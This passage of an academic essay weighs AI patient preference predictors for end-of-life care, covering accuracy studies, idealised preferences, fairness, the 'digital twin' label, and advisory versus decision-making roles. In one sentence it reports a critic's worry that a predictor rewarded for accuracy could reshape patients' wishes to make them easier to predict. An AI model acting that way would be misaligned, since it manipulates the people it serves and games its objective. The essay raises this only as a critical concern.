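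No one has yet completed and formally tested such a language model, but Starke, Schopp and colleagues tested conventional machine learning in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time.

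According to *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, 65.2 per cent of respondents in the Swiss survey wanted resuscitation, so a program that answered "yes" for everyone would be right about 65 per cent of the time. If the 70.6 per cent is the plain share of correct answers, the best model beat that program by about 5 points. The demographic model also beat the partners, so beating them doesn't show that a model has learned anything about one person's values.

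In the same survey, only 9.3 per cent of respondents correctly judged how likely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital, and people who overestimated the chances were more likely to want it. A predictor that matches their answers perfectly also reproduces choices that may rest on that mistake.

Builders have to decide whether this counts as success. On a BMJ blog, a team planning a resuscitation predictor asked whether to train it on the instructions patients had or on those they would have wanted. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) mean the P4 to be an idealised copy, which follows the patient's deeper values rather than the choice she would in fact make. They say that if a morbid fear of needles once led her to refuse a drip, doctors shouldn't withhold one now that she is unconscious.

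But the tests that Earp and colleagues propose don't fit that target. They would ask competent people about hypothetical scenarios and compare the answers with the predictions. Where possible, they would also study people shortly before they lose capacity and after they recover it. If someone with a fear of needles says she would refuse the drip, a P4 that correctly predicted what she would choose without the fear would be marked wrong. To test for that target, researchers would have to let competent people reflect on the predictions that differ from their answers, with decoy predictions mixed in.

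People's preferences may also have changed by the time they recover. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. A wrong prediction could then mean either that the P4 was wrong about what the patient had wanted or that she no longer wanted the same thing.

### Objections to the predictor

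Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, argues that we shouldn't expect a model trained to predict text to predict medical preferences. He notes that climate models also make predictions, but nobody would use one to find out what a patient wants. He adds that small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's answer. Earp and colleagues reply that combining several prompts may reduce this problem, that human surrogates are also sensitive to wording, and that only experiments can show how models and surrogates compare. This is a fair answer to the claim that a P4 can't work, but it gives no reason yet to rely on one.

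Sharadin objects on moral grounds that a system rewarded for accurate predictions may make people easier to predict by changing what they want. The danger is greatest while patients are still competent and reading the system's suggestions, which is also the only time they can correct the system.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a model fine-tuned on a patient's writing is unnecessary if she wrote something relevant to the decision and unhelpful if she didn't. If she once wrote that she would never want to live in her current condition, her family should read the message itself, with its date and context, because fine-tuning loses the difference between a serious remark and a joke. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people while still sounding like her. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the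 patient's own statements for and against a treatment and shows them word for word.

This argument is convincing for a P4 trained on emails and social media, but less so for one trained on a few hundred choices that S made between treatments in test cases. Each choice alone might reveal nothing about her view of tube feeding, but together they could show how she weighed survival against awareness, which quoting them one by one would not. Researchers would still have to show that such a model predicts her judgements better than copies of other people do.

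Past choices can also be poor evidence of what someone values. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences. If a patient asked for every treatment because she expected doctors to give up on her too soon, a copy could mistake her distrust for a wish to be kept alive in any condition, and only she could have said which was her reason.

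### Whether to call it a twin

Earp and colleagues call the P4 a kind of "digital psychological twin". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that the label overstates the likeness. The term comes from engineering, where a digital twin is a model of a physical system such as a turbine. Engineers update the model with sensor data and can measure how closely it matches the turbine. A language model trained on someone's writing stays the same after training, even as the person changes.

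Annoni and colleagues consider what it could mean for a system to be a person's "twin". The least demanding reading requires only that the system's answers be recognisable as hers. A stronger one also requires the system to have access to the information that shaped her life and to act as a single coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. The most demanding reading adds conscious experience like hers. They conclude that current systems don't meet any of these standards.

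Annoni and colleagues' evidence on the weakest standard comes from the program that imitated Daniel Dennett. Its makers put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the program, then asked readers to pick out Dennett's answers. Earp and colleagues had cited the program's answers as convincingly similar to his, but Annoni and colleagues stress that experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell them apart. The answers may well have been similar and still distinguishable, but a family that hears the word "twin" probably won't expect differences that blog readers can spot.

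They are right about the label, though a builder can ignore most of what they require of a twin. A copy that scores patients doesn't need the doctor's memories of her holidays or any experience of its own. Even the weakest standard is wrong for an idealised copy, because colleagues who know the doctor's habits should be able to tell the copy from her by the mistakes it doesn't make. Annoni and colleagues suggest that, ideally, the person herself would recognise the answers as ones she could have given and would endorse. That standard is closer to the right one, but they note that it can't be applied once she has died.

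### Advice and decisions

If the doctor is free to ignore the copy, fairly modest evidence is enough to start using it. Its predictions should be at least as accurate as hers, and it should match her values better than a generic model or a copy of a colleague does. She should also endorse its disagreements with her more often than she endorses decoy disagreements. It can then advise her on the kinds of case where it passed these tests, giving reasons she can check.

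However, a doctor who has just woken up may follow bad advice that she would reject at noon. The hospital should therefore also test the decisions she makes with the copy's help. For instance, it could show her the copy's advice on a randomly chosen half of her night shifts, then compare how patients fare and which decisions she later regrets with and without the advice.

Letting the copy decide in the person's place needs further justification. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the question of what a patient would have decided from the claim that others ought to act on the answer. Good predictions are evidence only about what the patient would have decided. To justify acting on them, the builder would need the person's advance agreement to the target, the data and the kinds of decision the copy may make. The evidence would also have to come from those kinds of decision, and someone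 would need the authority to stop the copy.

How accurate the copy has to be depends on who would decide without it and how much harm a mistake would do. In 2024, Earp and colleagues thought that a P4 would need to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates to be useful. After critics objected that this ignored its costs and risks, they conceded in 2026 that the case for using one would be strongest if it did much better than surrogates. For a patient with no family or friends to speak for her, a less accurate prediction might still be worth having. The stakes are also uneven in S's case, because her family can reconsider a decision to continue feeding her but can't undo her death.

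A P4 is safest to use before anyone needs it. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested that the P4 could draft a person's advance directive for her to correct and approve. She could test its predictions on cases she had thought about, remove values that weren't hers, and say whether to disregard her fear of needles. S did none of this, so a prediction about her could be only one piece of evidence for her husband and parents to weigh. They would need to see which of her own words or choices it was based on.
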